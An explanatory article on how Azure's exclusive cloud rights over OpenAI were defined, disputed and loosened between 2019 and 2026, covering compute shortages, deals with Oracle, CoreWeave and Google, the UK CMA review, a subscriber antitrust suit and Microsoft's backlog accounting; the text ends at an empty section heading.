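# Azure exclusivity in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements and its loosening from 2025

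## What Azure's exclusivity covered, and OpenAI's complaints about compute, 2016–2024

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rents out computing power. In July 2019 it became the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in steps. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal instead, which let it supply new capacity before OpenAI could turn to another provider. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and in April 2026 it agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. The companies have not published their contracts in full. Outsiders know about them from company announcements, securities filings, court exhibits, and press reports that often rely on unnamed sources.

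### Compute and the two kinds of exclusivity

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that a laboratory needs to train AI models and run them for users. Engineers train a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, by feeding it vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, using thousands of specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) at once. The model also needs compute for every answer it produces, a stage called inference, which for a popular product can cost more than training. The Economist estimated in May 2025 that each dollar spent training OpenAI's GPT-4 would lead to about four dollars a year in running costs. The estimate appears in the complaint in *Bryant et al. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a lawsuit that ChatGPT subscribers brought over Azure's exclusivity.

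A cloud provider rents out capacity in its data centres, so a customer can use thousands of chips without building anything. Some of OpenAI's customers use its models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the models, instead of through ChatGPT. For example, when a bank's customer-service program sends a question to an OpenAI model, the question goes through the API to a data centre, where the model runs and sends back an answer.

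An exclusive arrangement can therefore bind OpenAI in two ways. Supply exclusivity requires OpenAI to get its compute only from Azure. Access exclusivity requires customers' calls to OpenAI's models to run on Azure, wherever OpenAI gets its other compute. Under access exclusivity alone, OpenAI could train a model on Amazon's machines, but the bank's question would still have to run on Azure. The distinction made no practical difference while Azure supplied everything. It began to matter in January 2025, when supply exclusivity loosened but access exclusivity remained, which it did until April 2026.

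### How Microsoft won OpenAI from Amazon

The best evidence on how the arrangement began comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. The record is partial because Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his claims, but it includes emails that Microsoft's executives never expected outsiders to read.

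When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it listed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, as a donor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had called Microsoft. By August 2016, according to an internal Microsoft slide deck, OpenAI was running its research on AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. The contract was up for renewal that September. In late August, Altman wrote to Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and he complained about Amazon's terms, especially its marketing demands. In November, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would use Azure as its primary cloud platform.

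Azure was OpenAI's primary cloud but not its exclusive one. OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told Nadella in June 2017 that the project needed 10,000 servers with the newest Nvidia chips. Altman made a formal pitch in August, putting the cost at "something like $300 million at Azure list prices" in a message quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, answered that the deal would make financial sense only if it directly brought in more than $500 million in additional revenue. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the Dota 2 work to Google.

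By January 2018, Microsoft manager Brett Tanzer was struggling to find an internal sponsor for a larger deal with OpenAI, and he noticed that OpenAI's people had been visiting the side of Lake Washington where Amazon has its headquarters. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left, but he was not sure that avoiding the reputational damage was worth what OpenAI wanted.

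Concern about Google changed Microsoft's mind in 2019. That June, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. OpenAI had meanwhile turned from games to language models, which Nadella and Scott thought more promising than the alternatives. Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, argued that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure revenue than from its investment return, which OpenAI's new structure capped. By that reasoning, an exclusivity clause was very valuable because it ensured that OpenAI's growing spending on computing went to Azure.

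### The terms of 2019 and 2023

On 22 July 2019 the companies announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft (2019) used the phrase "exclusive computing partnership" in the heading of its release, but the commitments in the text were looser. OpenAI would port its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become its "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology. In its own post that day, which the subscribers reproduce in their complaint, OpenAI wrote more firmly that Microsoft would become "our exclusive cloud provider". Neither announcement defined the phrase.

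The exclusivity most naturally means that Azure would be OpenAI's only cloud supplier, though OpenAI took time to move to it. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had paid Google more than $120 million for cloud services in 2019 and 2020 combined and had since operated "mostly" on Azure. It also reported that much of Microsoft's $1 billion investment had come as Azure credits.

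OpenAI got the computing power that Microsoft had refused it two years earlier. In return, Microsoft got the cloud rights, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion. It also got approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, because major decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the partners' money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but did not disclose this until January 2023.

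The announcement of 23 January 2023 was much more explicit. Microsoft wrote that Azure, as exclusive cloud provider, would "power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". Research and products fall under supply exclusivity, but API services also include customers' calls, so the sentence covered both kinds of exclusivity without separating them. Microsoft used almost the same language in its 2024 annual report, where misstatements carry penalties under securities law.

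*Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (Goldman, 2024) noted that the sum this time was $10 billion, much of it in cloud compute rather than cash. This guaranteed OpenAI capacity and Azure a customer. Other terms are known only through the press. According to The Information, Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI received about 20% of what Microsoft earned by selling OpenAI's models to Azure customers, or roughly $200 million annualised by mid-2024. Microsoft also put the models into its own products, among them Copilot, an assistant that competes with ChatGPT.

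### What OpenAI's leaders said about the shortage

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI lacked the computing capacity to keep up with demand. In mid-January 2023 Altman texted Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity and delivering a bad user experience". Two weeks later he reported that ChatGPT had six million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and that 50 million people had been turned away. These messages are first-hand evidence of a shortage, but Altman was explaining why he was in a hurry to charge for subscriptions, not complaining about Azure.

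Signs of friction with Microsoft itself came later, from unnamed sources. The New York Times, which spoke to 19 people involved, reported that in the autumn of 2023 Altman had asked Nadella for billions more. According to a summary of that report by The Decoder, an AI news site, Nadella seemed open to the idea until OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November. Altman returned within days, but Microsoft afterwards refused repeated requests for money and compute, though it agreed to reduce OpenAI's computing costs somewhat.

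The shortage also had consequences inside OpenAI. Citing unnamed sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never given a team working on the control of highly dangerous AI the share of compute it had publicly promised. That complaint was about how OpenAI's own management divided the compute it had.

OpenAI's sharpest criticism of Microsoft dates from October 2024. After OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told some employees that the company would do more to secure its own data centres and chips instead of relying solely on Microsoft. The Information reported this, citing one person who heard the remarks. Friar had reportedly also told shareholders that Microsoft was too slow to provide enough processing power. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*, Altman feared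 falling behind Musk's AI company, xAI, which was building a very large computing cluster in Memphis. The trade press repeated the story, but its reports relied on The Information and do not confirm it independently.

OpenAI's leaders were more careful on the record. TechCrunch reported on 31 October 2024 that Altman had partly blamed strained capacity for the delay of a promised feature that would let ChatGPT's voice mode respond to what a phone's camera showed. He did not mention Microsoft in the passage that the subscribers quote in their complaint. Friar came closer to naming it in January 2026, when she wrote that OpenAI had "relied on a single compute provider" three years earlier and that a wider range of providers now gave it "compute certainty". The shortage is therefore well attested, but the charge that Microsoft was too slow rests on unnamed sources. A separate complaint, about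 reaching customers on other clouds, followed in 2026.

### The Oracle arrangement of June 2024

By the time of those remarks, OpenAI was already using a second company's data centres. On 11 June 2024 Oracle (2024), a database and cloud company, announced that it was working with Microsoft and OpenAI to extend the Azure AI platform onto Oracle's cloud, giving OpenAI more capacity. OpenAI then said, in a clarification reported by The Decoder, that its cloud relationship with Microsoft had not changed. It said it would use the Oracle capacity for inference and "other needs", and would keep pre-training its most advanced models on supercomputers built with Microsoft. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

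The Oracle deal can be read as an exception to Azure's supply exclusivity. Oracle owned the machines, its headline presented OpenAI as having selected them, and The Information's sources described Microsoft as only marginally involved. The deal can also be read as a subcontract, with Azure still the supplier. According to the same sources, as relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI ran Azure's infrastructure on the Oracle servers, and the deal counted towards Azure's revenue. Microsoft's annual report for the fiscal year to 30 June 2024, published after the Oracle announcement, also supports this second reading, since it still described Azure as powering all of OpenAI's workloads.

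The subcontractor reading fits the evidence better, though Oracle's announcement leaves out who signed the lease and who paid. If it is right, supply exclusivity remained legally in force, with OpenAI still buying Azure and Microsoft still booking the revenue, but OpenAI no longer depended entirely on Microsoft to find the buildings and chips. The Information reported in October 2024 that the contract let OpenAI explore other data-centre options, but without the text, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had a standing right to do so or needed Microsoft's consent each time.

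### Did exclusivity cause the shortage?

Critics of exclusivity start from the companies' own statements that OpenAI could get compute only from Azure. They argue that OpenAI's demand then outgrew what Azure delivered, and that other providers had capacity, or could have built it, and would have sold it to OpenAI. They conclude that the clause left OpenAI with less compute than it would otherwise have had. The subscribers in *Bryant* also allege that Microsoft deliberately held supply back from a competitor.

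The main dispute is whether other providers could have helped, since the contract terms and the unmet demand are not seriously in doubt. Some evidence suggests they could have. When Microsoft turned down the Dota 2 project in 2017, before any exclusivity, OpenAI went to Google, an option it no longer had after 2019. xAI's rapid construction in Memphis suggests that a determined buyer could get chips in 2024, and Oracle evidently had capacity to offer that June. Altman later said that OpenAI was no longer "compute-constrained", which Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* connected with the end of Microsoft's exclusive status.

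But the Oracle deal also fits the rival explanation, that AI chips, and data centres with the power to run them, were scarce for every buyer, so another cloud provider would have kept OpenAI waiting too. Even with permission to look elsewhere, OpenAI's June deal was for servers at a site in Abilene, Texas, that was still under construction, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had been working for months with the chipmaker Broadcom on its own chip, which makes more sense if chips themselves were a bottleneck. Altman's later relief is also ambiguous, because new capacity was coming into service across the industry as the contract loosened.

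Nadella testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and that it had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. He was describing the decision to invest rather than answering the 2024 complaints, and he had an interest in presenting Microsoft as generous. Still, Microsoft is unlikely to have deliberately undermined a partner it supplied at the expense of its own researchers. It also stood to lose money by restricting OpenAI's compute, since it received a share of OpenAI's revenue in addition to payments for Azure.

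The two explanations are partly compatible. General scarcity can explain why no provider could have met all of OpenAI's demand in 2023, while exclusivity kept OpenAI from making up Azure's shortfall by buying smaller amounts from several others. Even without the clause, moving to another provider would have been slow. The Information's source said in 2023 that OpenAI's models depended so heavily on Microsoft's hardware and software that porting them would be difficult. The evidence supports the claim that exclusivity made OpenAI dependent on how fast Microsoft added capacity, but it does not establish that Microsoft withheld compute on purpose.

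### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers made the stronger claim in federal court in California on 13 October 2025, suing only Microsoft. They asked for triple damages and an injunction that would include "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

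The plaintiffs' main evidence is OpenAI's prices. Developers pay for API use by the token, a fragment of text about a word long or shorter. The plaintiffs allege that in March 2025 OpenAI charged $150 per million input tokens for its o1 Pro model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its R1 model and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The plaintiffs call these models functionally equivalent. In June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google, and OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by 80%. The plaintiffs describe this as a natural experiment, a case in which events that no researcher arranged change one factor and so reveal its effect.

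It is a poor experiment because other factors were also changing. DeepSeek had set off a price war in January, which the plaintiffs themselves recount at length, so OpenAI had reason to cut prices regardless of its contract. Microsoft had also replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal that month. The price comparison sets OpenAI's most expensive model against some very cheap ones. The plaintiffs say they overpaid from November 2022 to 1 February 2025, so the March price gap and the June price cut both fall outside the period of the alleged harm.

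ChatGPT Plus, the subscription that the named plaintiffs bought, cost $20 a month in February 2023 and still cost about $20 when they sued. They argue that OpenAI overcharged them by giving less for the same fee, through usage limits, slower responses and delayed features. That is possible, and Altman's remarks on the delayed voice feature support their claim, but a decline in service is much harder to measure than a price increase.

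In motions filed in December 2025, Microsoft called the suit devoid of fact and economic sense, according to Riley (2025), *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*. It also argued that OpenAI's terms of use required the subscribers to settle their claims through private arbitration instead of in court. At a hearing in April 2026, it added that any injury was indirect and speculative, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned the arbitration argument at the hearing and later rejected it, but he dismissed the antitrust claim, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported. A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a legal claim. No court has yet heard evidence in the case on why OpenAI ran short of compute.

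## The right of first refusal and the deals made under it, January–October 2025

While Microsoft held its right of first refusal, OpenAI signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with other providers. Microsoft announced the right on 21 January 2025 and gave it up that October, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm that advised OpenAI.

### How the right worked

A right of first refusal usually applies once there is an outside offer. For example, a landlord who finds a buyer for a building must show the terms to the tenant who holds the right, and may sell to the buyer only if the tenant declines to match them. OpenAI was the buyer, so the equivalent would be to show Microsoft a quote from Oracle and let Microsoft supply the same capacity on the same terms if it chose.

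Exclusivity is stricter than a right of first refusal. Under it, OpenAI would have needed a waiver from Microsoft to go to Oracle, even if Microsoft had nothing to sell. A right of first offer is weaker, because OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft for a bid first but could have turned it down and looked for a better one. A preference, like the "preferred partner" status in Microsoft's 2019 release, ordinarily gives the favoured company no power to block a deal.

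The best public description of Microsoft's right comes from the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which obtained evidence from both companies. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) redacts the mechanics but says that OpenAI was free to get "any shortfall" from third parties. For example, if OpenAI needed 100,000 new chips, it had to ask Microsoft first. If Microsoft agreed to provide only 60,000, OpenAI could get the other 40,000 elsewhere, and if Microsoft declined outright, OpenAI could get all 100,000 elsewhere. Customers' API calls had to run on Azure in every case.

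Neither company has published how long Microsoft had to answer, whether it had to match a rival's price, or what happened if it accepted a request and then delivered late. It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed a rival's offer first. CNBC's account, carried in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft loses status as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider* (2025), said that OpenAI went to Microsoft before checking with other parties, which resembles a right of first offer. The word "shortfall" counts against that reading because it suggests that OpenAI had to take whatever Microsoft was willing to supply. The CMA also wrote that the loosening had "important limitations", at least one of which applied to particular contract years, but it redacted the details.

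### The January agreement and Stargate

Microsoft announced the change in a blog post that mostly stressed what would stay the same. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, the revenue sharing and Azure's exclusivity on the API would continue under a contract running to 2030. The right of first refusal applied only to new capacity, so OpenAI still had to buy what it had already agreed to. OpenAI had also made "a new, large Azure commitment" covering its products and training, but Microsoft did not say how large.

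Later that month, Microsoft's Amy Hood said that Azure commercial bookings, a measure of newly signed business, had risen 67% year on year in the last months of 2024, largely because of OpenAI, CFO Dive reported. The percentage includes other customers, so OpenAI's share can't be calculated from it, but it suggests that OpenAI signed a very large contract before the announcement. The CMA's footnotes also point to an earlier date, since their source for the terms of the new arrangement is submissions that Microsoft and OpenAI made in mid-October 2024, the same month as Altman and Friar's reported remarks to employees.

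According to the January post, Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's building of additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The CMA described this as a waiver and listed it separately from the right of first refusal. Microsoft had already agreed to this capacity, so OpenAI presumably did not have to offer it to Microsoft again. The CMA redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's later buying the waiver covered.

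According to the CMA, this waiver enabled OpenAI to pursue Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House the same day. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations.

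Microsoft was one of Stargate's technology partners but not one of its first shareholders, and OpenAI said its use of Azure would keep growing. The $500 billion was a target, and Musk publicly doubted that the partners had the money. GeekWire reported that when Nadella was asked about those doubts the next morning, he answered, "I'm good for my $80 billion," referring to Microsoft's own capital budget for that fiscal year.

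### CoreWeave

OpenAI's first large contract after the change was with CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. On 10 March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a deal worth up to $11.9 billion, under which OpenAI would receive $350 million of CoreWeave's stock. OpenAI would use the capacity to train models and deliver them to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. A second deal, worth up to $4 billion through 2029, followed in May, according to a CoreWeave filing reported by Fortune.

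OpenAI had probably been using CoreWeave's machines through Microsoft before the March contract made it a direct customer. Microsoft had been renting from CoreWeave to supplement Azure, which was OpenAI's exclusive supplier for most of that time. Altman said in a video for CoreWeave's investors that CoreWeave's computing power had helped create some of OpenAI's best-known models.

This deal also offers the closest thing to evidence of a refusal. Microsoft had an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional capacity from CoreWeave and chose not to use it, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (2025), after which OpenAI "snapped up the contract". Both companies declined to comment, and CoreWeave's chief executive had called OpenAI's deal a "net new contract", which seems somewhat at odds with Semafor's version. If the sources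 are right, Microsoft passed up this capacity, but the option was part of its own dealings with CoreWeave. No public document shows that OpenAI brought its need to Microsoft under the right of first refusal and was turned down.

### Google Cloud

The deal with Google was more surprising, because Google competes with OpenAI in AI models as well as with Microsoft in cloud services. Reuters reported it on 10 June 2025, citing unnamed sources. According to the Reuters report, carried in BusinessWorld as *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry*, the two companies had talked for months, but OpenAI's lock-in with Microsoft had blocked a deal. They finalised it in May, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Taps Google’s Cloud Service for Extra Computing Capacity*. OpenAI wanted more computing capacity, and neither company announced the deal's value. Google declined to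 comment in June, but OpenAI formally listed it as a cloud partner in July, according to Carroll (2025) in *OpenAI gets the green light to see other clouds*.

The order of events suggests that the January change mattered, since OpenAI had wanted Google's capacity earlier but could not get it. It is unknown whether Microsoft then declined to supply the capacity itself. The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft allege that it let OpenAI buy from Google, which is equally consistent with Microsoft declining to supply the capacity or granting another waiver.

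### Oracle

The Oracle contract was far larger than the others. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (22 July 2025) announced 4.5 gigawatts of new American data-centre capacity, measured by the power the sites can draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Together with the site in Abilene, Texas, the agreement brought Stargate to more than 5 gigawatts under development, enough to run over two million chips.

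OpenAI did not disclose the price of its July agreement with Oracle, but *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $30 billion a year. In September, after Oracle disclosed about $455 billion in remaining performance obligations (backlog, or contracted revenue not yet recognised), the press reported a $300 billion contract starting in 2027. OpenAI (2025) confirmed on 23 September that the July agreement exceeded $300 billion over five years. That averages more than $60 billion a year, over twice the Journal's figure. Payments that start low and rise as buildings open could explain some of the difference, but OpenAI has not published a payment schedule.

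The Oracle capacity was for both training and inference. OpenAI was already running early workloads of both kinds at Abilene, where Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia's newest chips in June. The new sites may have fallen under the January waiver because they were part of Stargate, in which case OpenAI did not have to offer Microsoft the chance to provide the capacity first. If 4.5 gigawatts exceeded what the waiver allowed, or if OpenAI meant to use most of it to serve ChatGPT, Microsoft would have had to decline to provide the capacity before OpenAI could get it from Oracle.

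Nadella came closest to an on-the-record answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told him that Microsoft had turned Oracle into a major cloud company "by refusing this business, by giving away the right of first refusal". Nadella did not dispute the refusal, and replied that it made no sense to become "a hoster for one model company" on contracts with a limited time horizon. This is good evidence that Microsoft chose not to compete for the business that went to Oracle, although Nadella did not say that OpenAI had made a formal request.

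### Why Microsoft let the business go

Nadella explained that Microsoft did not want to depend on one customer. He argued that a cloud provider makes much of its profit from selling databases, storage and other services alongside AI chips to many companies. An AI laboratory renting bare machines buys few of these services, and once it is big enough it will build its own data centres, leaving Microsoft with buildings designed for someone else's models.

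Nadella gave two further reasons for building more slowly. Each new generation of Nvidia chips needs different power and cooling, so a company that builds everything at once gets stuck with one generation for years. Location also matters, because European data rules can prevent Microsoft from answering a European customer's request from a data center in Texas. He repeated the argument in 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, calling the choice not to give all of Microsoft's compute to one company "the fundamental decision".

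There are signs of the same caution from before the deals, which matter because an executive explaining lost business has every reason to describe it as a choice. On a podcast released in December 2024, Nadella said that Altman had to accommodate "the discipline that we need on our end". Hood had by then slowed data-centre spending, having doubted the company's internal projections in late 2024, according to colleagues quoted anonymously in Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026). Outside estimates indicate the scale of the retreat. SemiAnalysis had counted more than 5 gigawatts of preliminary agreements that Microsoft signed in 2023 and 2024, as The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* reported. Patel told Nadella that his forecast of Microsoft's capacity in 2028 had fallen from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about nine and a half, and that Google,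 Meta, Amazon and Oracle had taken over sites Microsoft gave up.

A second explanation is that Microsoft had no capacity to offer. Hood told investors that demand exceeded Azure's supply, according to ITPro's *Data center constraints pinch as Microsoft reports soaring AI demand*. A supplier that is already turning customers away has to refuse a large new order for immediate delivery. This explanation fits the Oracle contract less well, because most of it was for buildings that did not yet exist and that Microsoft had time to build itself. It also can't explain why Microsoft passed up CoreWeave's capacity, if Semafor's sources are right. And Microsoft caused part of its later shortage by slowing construction in 2024.

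Still, money alone could not have secured quick delivery from any provider. In December 2025, Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Oracle had delayed some of its data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials.

OpenAI may also have pushed Microsoft into the change. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen attributed Microsoft's cancelled leases to OpenAI's shift towards Oracle and other partners. Microsoft strongly disputed the analysts' suggestion that it was pulling out of leases. Nadella had acknowledged some pressure in December 2024, when he said "I have to accommodate" Altman's ambitions.

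Pressure from OpenAI probably explains why Microsoft loosened the contract. If Microsoft had only wanted to sell less, it could have waived exclusivity one deal at a time, as it may have done for Oracle in June 2024. But that pressure doesn't explain why Microsoft declined to supply so much of the new capacity when it had the first right to do so. The best-supported explanation is that Microsoft was cautious about relying on a single customer, and the shortage made the choice easier.

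SemiAnalysis called Microsoft's handling of the period a "fumble", and Patel estimated that Oracle was earning gross margins of 35% on work Microsoft had not wanted. Nadella denied to Stratechery that Microsoft had underinvested, but said in the same interview that the company was short of supply and turning away smaller AI laboratories. By late 2025 Microsoft was renting chips from several specialised providers, and in March 2026 it took over a Texas data-centre project that OpenAI had declined (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). This suggests that Hood's doubts about demand in late 2024 were too pessimistic. It is still consistent with Nadella's wish for a broader set of customers, because Microsoft can put that capacity to other uses.

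### The UK regulator on compute and control

The CMA had been investigating since December 2023 whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. It began after OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated Altman, whom Microsoft had backed. UK merger law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's commercial policy from "de facto control", the ability to decide that policy. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019. The CMA could review the partnership only if that influence had since grown into control.

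The CMA treated the supply of compute as one of three possible sources of control, alongside investment and rights over OpenAI's technology. A company that cannot train or run its models without one supplier has reason to avoid upsetting that supplier, even if the supplier has no seat on its board. The CMA concluded from internal documents and OpenAI's submissions that Microsoft's hold over compute let it put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. It also found that Microsoft's conduct, the details of which it redacted, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI provided some of this evidence while renegotiating the contract, when it had an interest in stressing its dependence.

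On 5 March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control, and that the CMA therefore had no jurisdiction to review the partnership. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. It judged that Microsoft could still use compute to exert "a high degree of influence", partly because the API remained exclusive to Azure. The CMA added that its decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

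Microsoft stood to benefit from this outcome. On 13 January, eight days before the public announcement, it told the CMA that it was "no longer OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier in practice". The investigation may have given Microsoft another reason to loosen the contract, though no public evidence shows that it did. The CMA also reached its view of OpenAI's dependence before most of the evidence was available. OpenAI announced its first CoreWeave contract five days after the decision, and the Google and Oracle deals came later.

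## The $250 billion Azure commitment and what it binds OpenAI to buy

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's announcement called the $250 billion "incremental", meaning it came on top of the Azure services OpenAI had already agreed to buy.

The exchange was part of a larger settlement. OpenAI was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the change and received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. It also gained the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) without OpenAI. AGI loosely means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds well above the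 size of the systems that trained the leading models of 2025. Because so many terms changed at once, nobody outside the companies can say how much of the $250 billion OpenAI committed in return for ending the right of first refusal.

The new agreement requires OpenAI to buy a fixed amount from Azure but lets it buy anything beyond that elsewhere without asking Microsoft. Microsoft's earlier right of first refusal had not guaranteed it any particular amount of business, and Microsoft had let much of the new capacity go to Oracle and others while it held that right. A guaranteed sale was therefore probably worth more to it.

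### Commitment, investment, revenue and backlog

OpenAI's $250 billion purchase commitment is a contract to buy that amount of Azure services over time, so Microsoft neither received nor earned the full sum when the commitment was made in October 2025. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is separate and far smaller. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in funding in return for a stake in the company, and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to a summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2026).

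When a customer signs a long contract, Microsoft adds the contract's value to its backlog of contracted revenue. If OpenAI then used $8 billion of Azure services in a quarter, Microsoft would record $8 billion of revenue and reduce the backlog by the same amount. If OpenAI had paid only $5 billion by the end of the quarter, Microsoft would record the other $3 billion as a receivable, which is money a customer owes.

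### What the companies have not disclosed

The announcement gives no term, yearly minimum or penalty for falling short, and these details matter more than the total. The commitment would be close to a debt if OpenAI had to pay $25 billion a year for ten years whether or not it used the capacity, but closer to a forecast if the same total came with no yearly minimum and a small cancellation fee. The companies also haven't said whether prices fall as chips improve, or what happens if Microsoft delivers late.

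In January 2026, an analyst asked Hood whether Microsoft was buying chips that would outlast its contracts. She answered that Microsoft had already sold the GPUs in some of its largest customers' contracts for their entire useful life. Microsoft spreads the cost of such equipment over six years. Hood did not name OpenAI in her answer, but if its contract follows the pattern, OpenAI has committed to each batch of chips for about six years, and the whole commitment could run longer because the batches arrive at different times.

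### The commitment in Microsoft's accounts

The day after the announcement, Microsoft (2025) reported a commercial backlog of $392 billion at the end of September, excluding the new $250 billion. Three months later the backlog was $625 billion, and Hood attributed about 45% of it to OpenAI. In October, when an analyst raised the risk of depending on a few customers, she had described the variety of products and customers in the backlog but given no share for OpenAI. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported growth rates with and without OpenAI. OpenAI's share for those two dates therefore has to be estimated.

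| End of | Commercial backlog | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $392 billion | At least $30 billion, or 8% (estimate) |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | About $281 billion, or 45% (Microsoft's percentage) |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | About $255 billion, or 38% (estimate) |

The September estimate comes from subtracting the new commitment from OpenAI's part of the December backlog. That part was about $281 billion, and the new commitment can account for at most $250 billion of it, so roughly $30 billion or more must come from older contracts. The December growth rates imply a similar sum a year earlier. Backlog from other customers had grown 28% in a year to about $344 billion, so it was about $269 billion in December 2024. The total backlog that month was $298 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, which leaves about $29 billion for OpenAI. That is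 also a rough ceiling for the "new, large Azure commitment" that Microsoft announced in January 2025 without a figure.

Hood said that the backlog had grown 84% in the year to June 2026, or 25% without OpenAI. It was $368 billion in June 2025, so it grew to about $677 billion. If OpenAI accounted for $30 billion of the 2025 figure, the other customers' share grew from $338 billion to about $422 billion, leaving about $255 billion for OpenAI in June 2026. Each additional $10 billion of OpenAI contracts in the 2025 backlog would raise that estimate by $12.5 billion.

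Microsoft reports its backlog "net of reserves", presumably a deduction for amounts it may not collect, so the face value of OpenAI's contracts may be higher than these figures. The backlog rose by $233 billion in the last quarter of 2025, less than OpenAI's new $250 billion commitment, even though Microsoft also added a large order from Anthropic. Revenue that Microsoft recognised during the quarter explains some of the gap, and the reserves may explain more.

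Microsoft's accounts show no sign that the companies cut the $250 billion commitment when they rewrote their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft reported that month that its total backlog was $627 billion at the end of March, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts it at $677 billion in September. Ordinary use would have reduced OpenAI's part of the backlog by perhaps $15 billion between December and June, leaving about $265 billion. The estimate of $255 billion is close enough to that figure that a large cut is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

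### How long $250 billion would last

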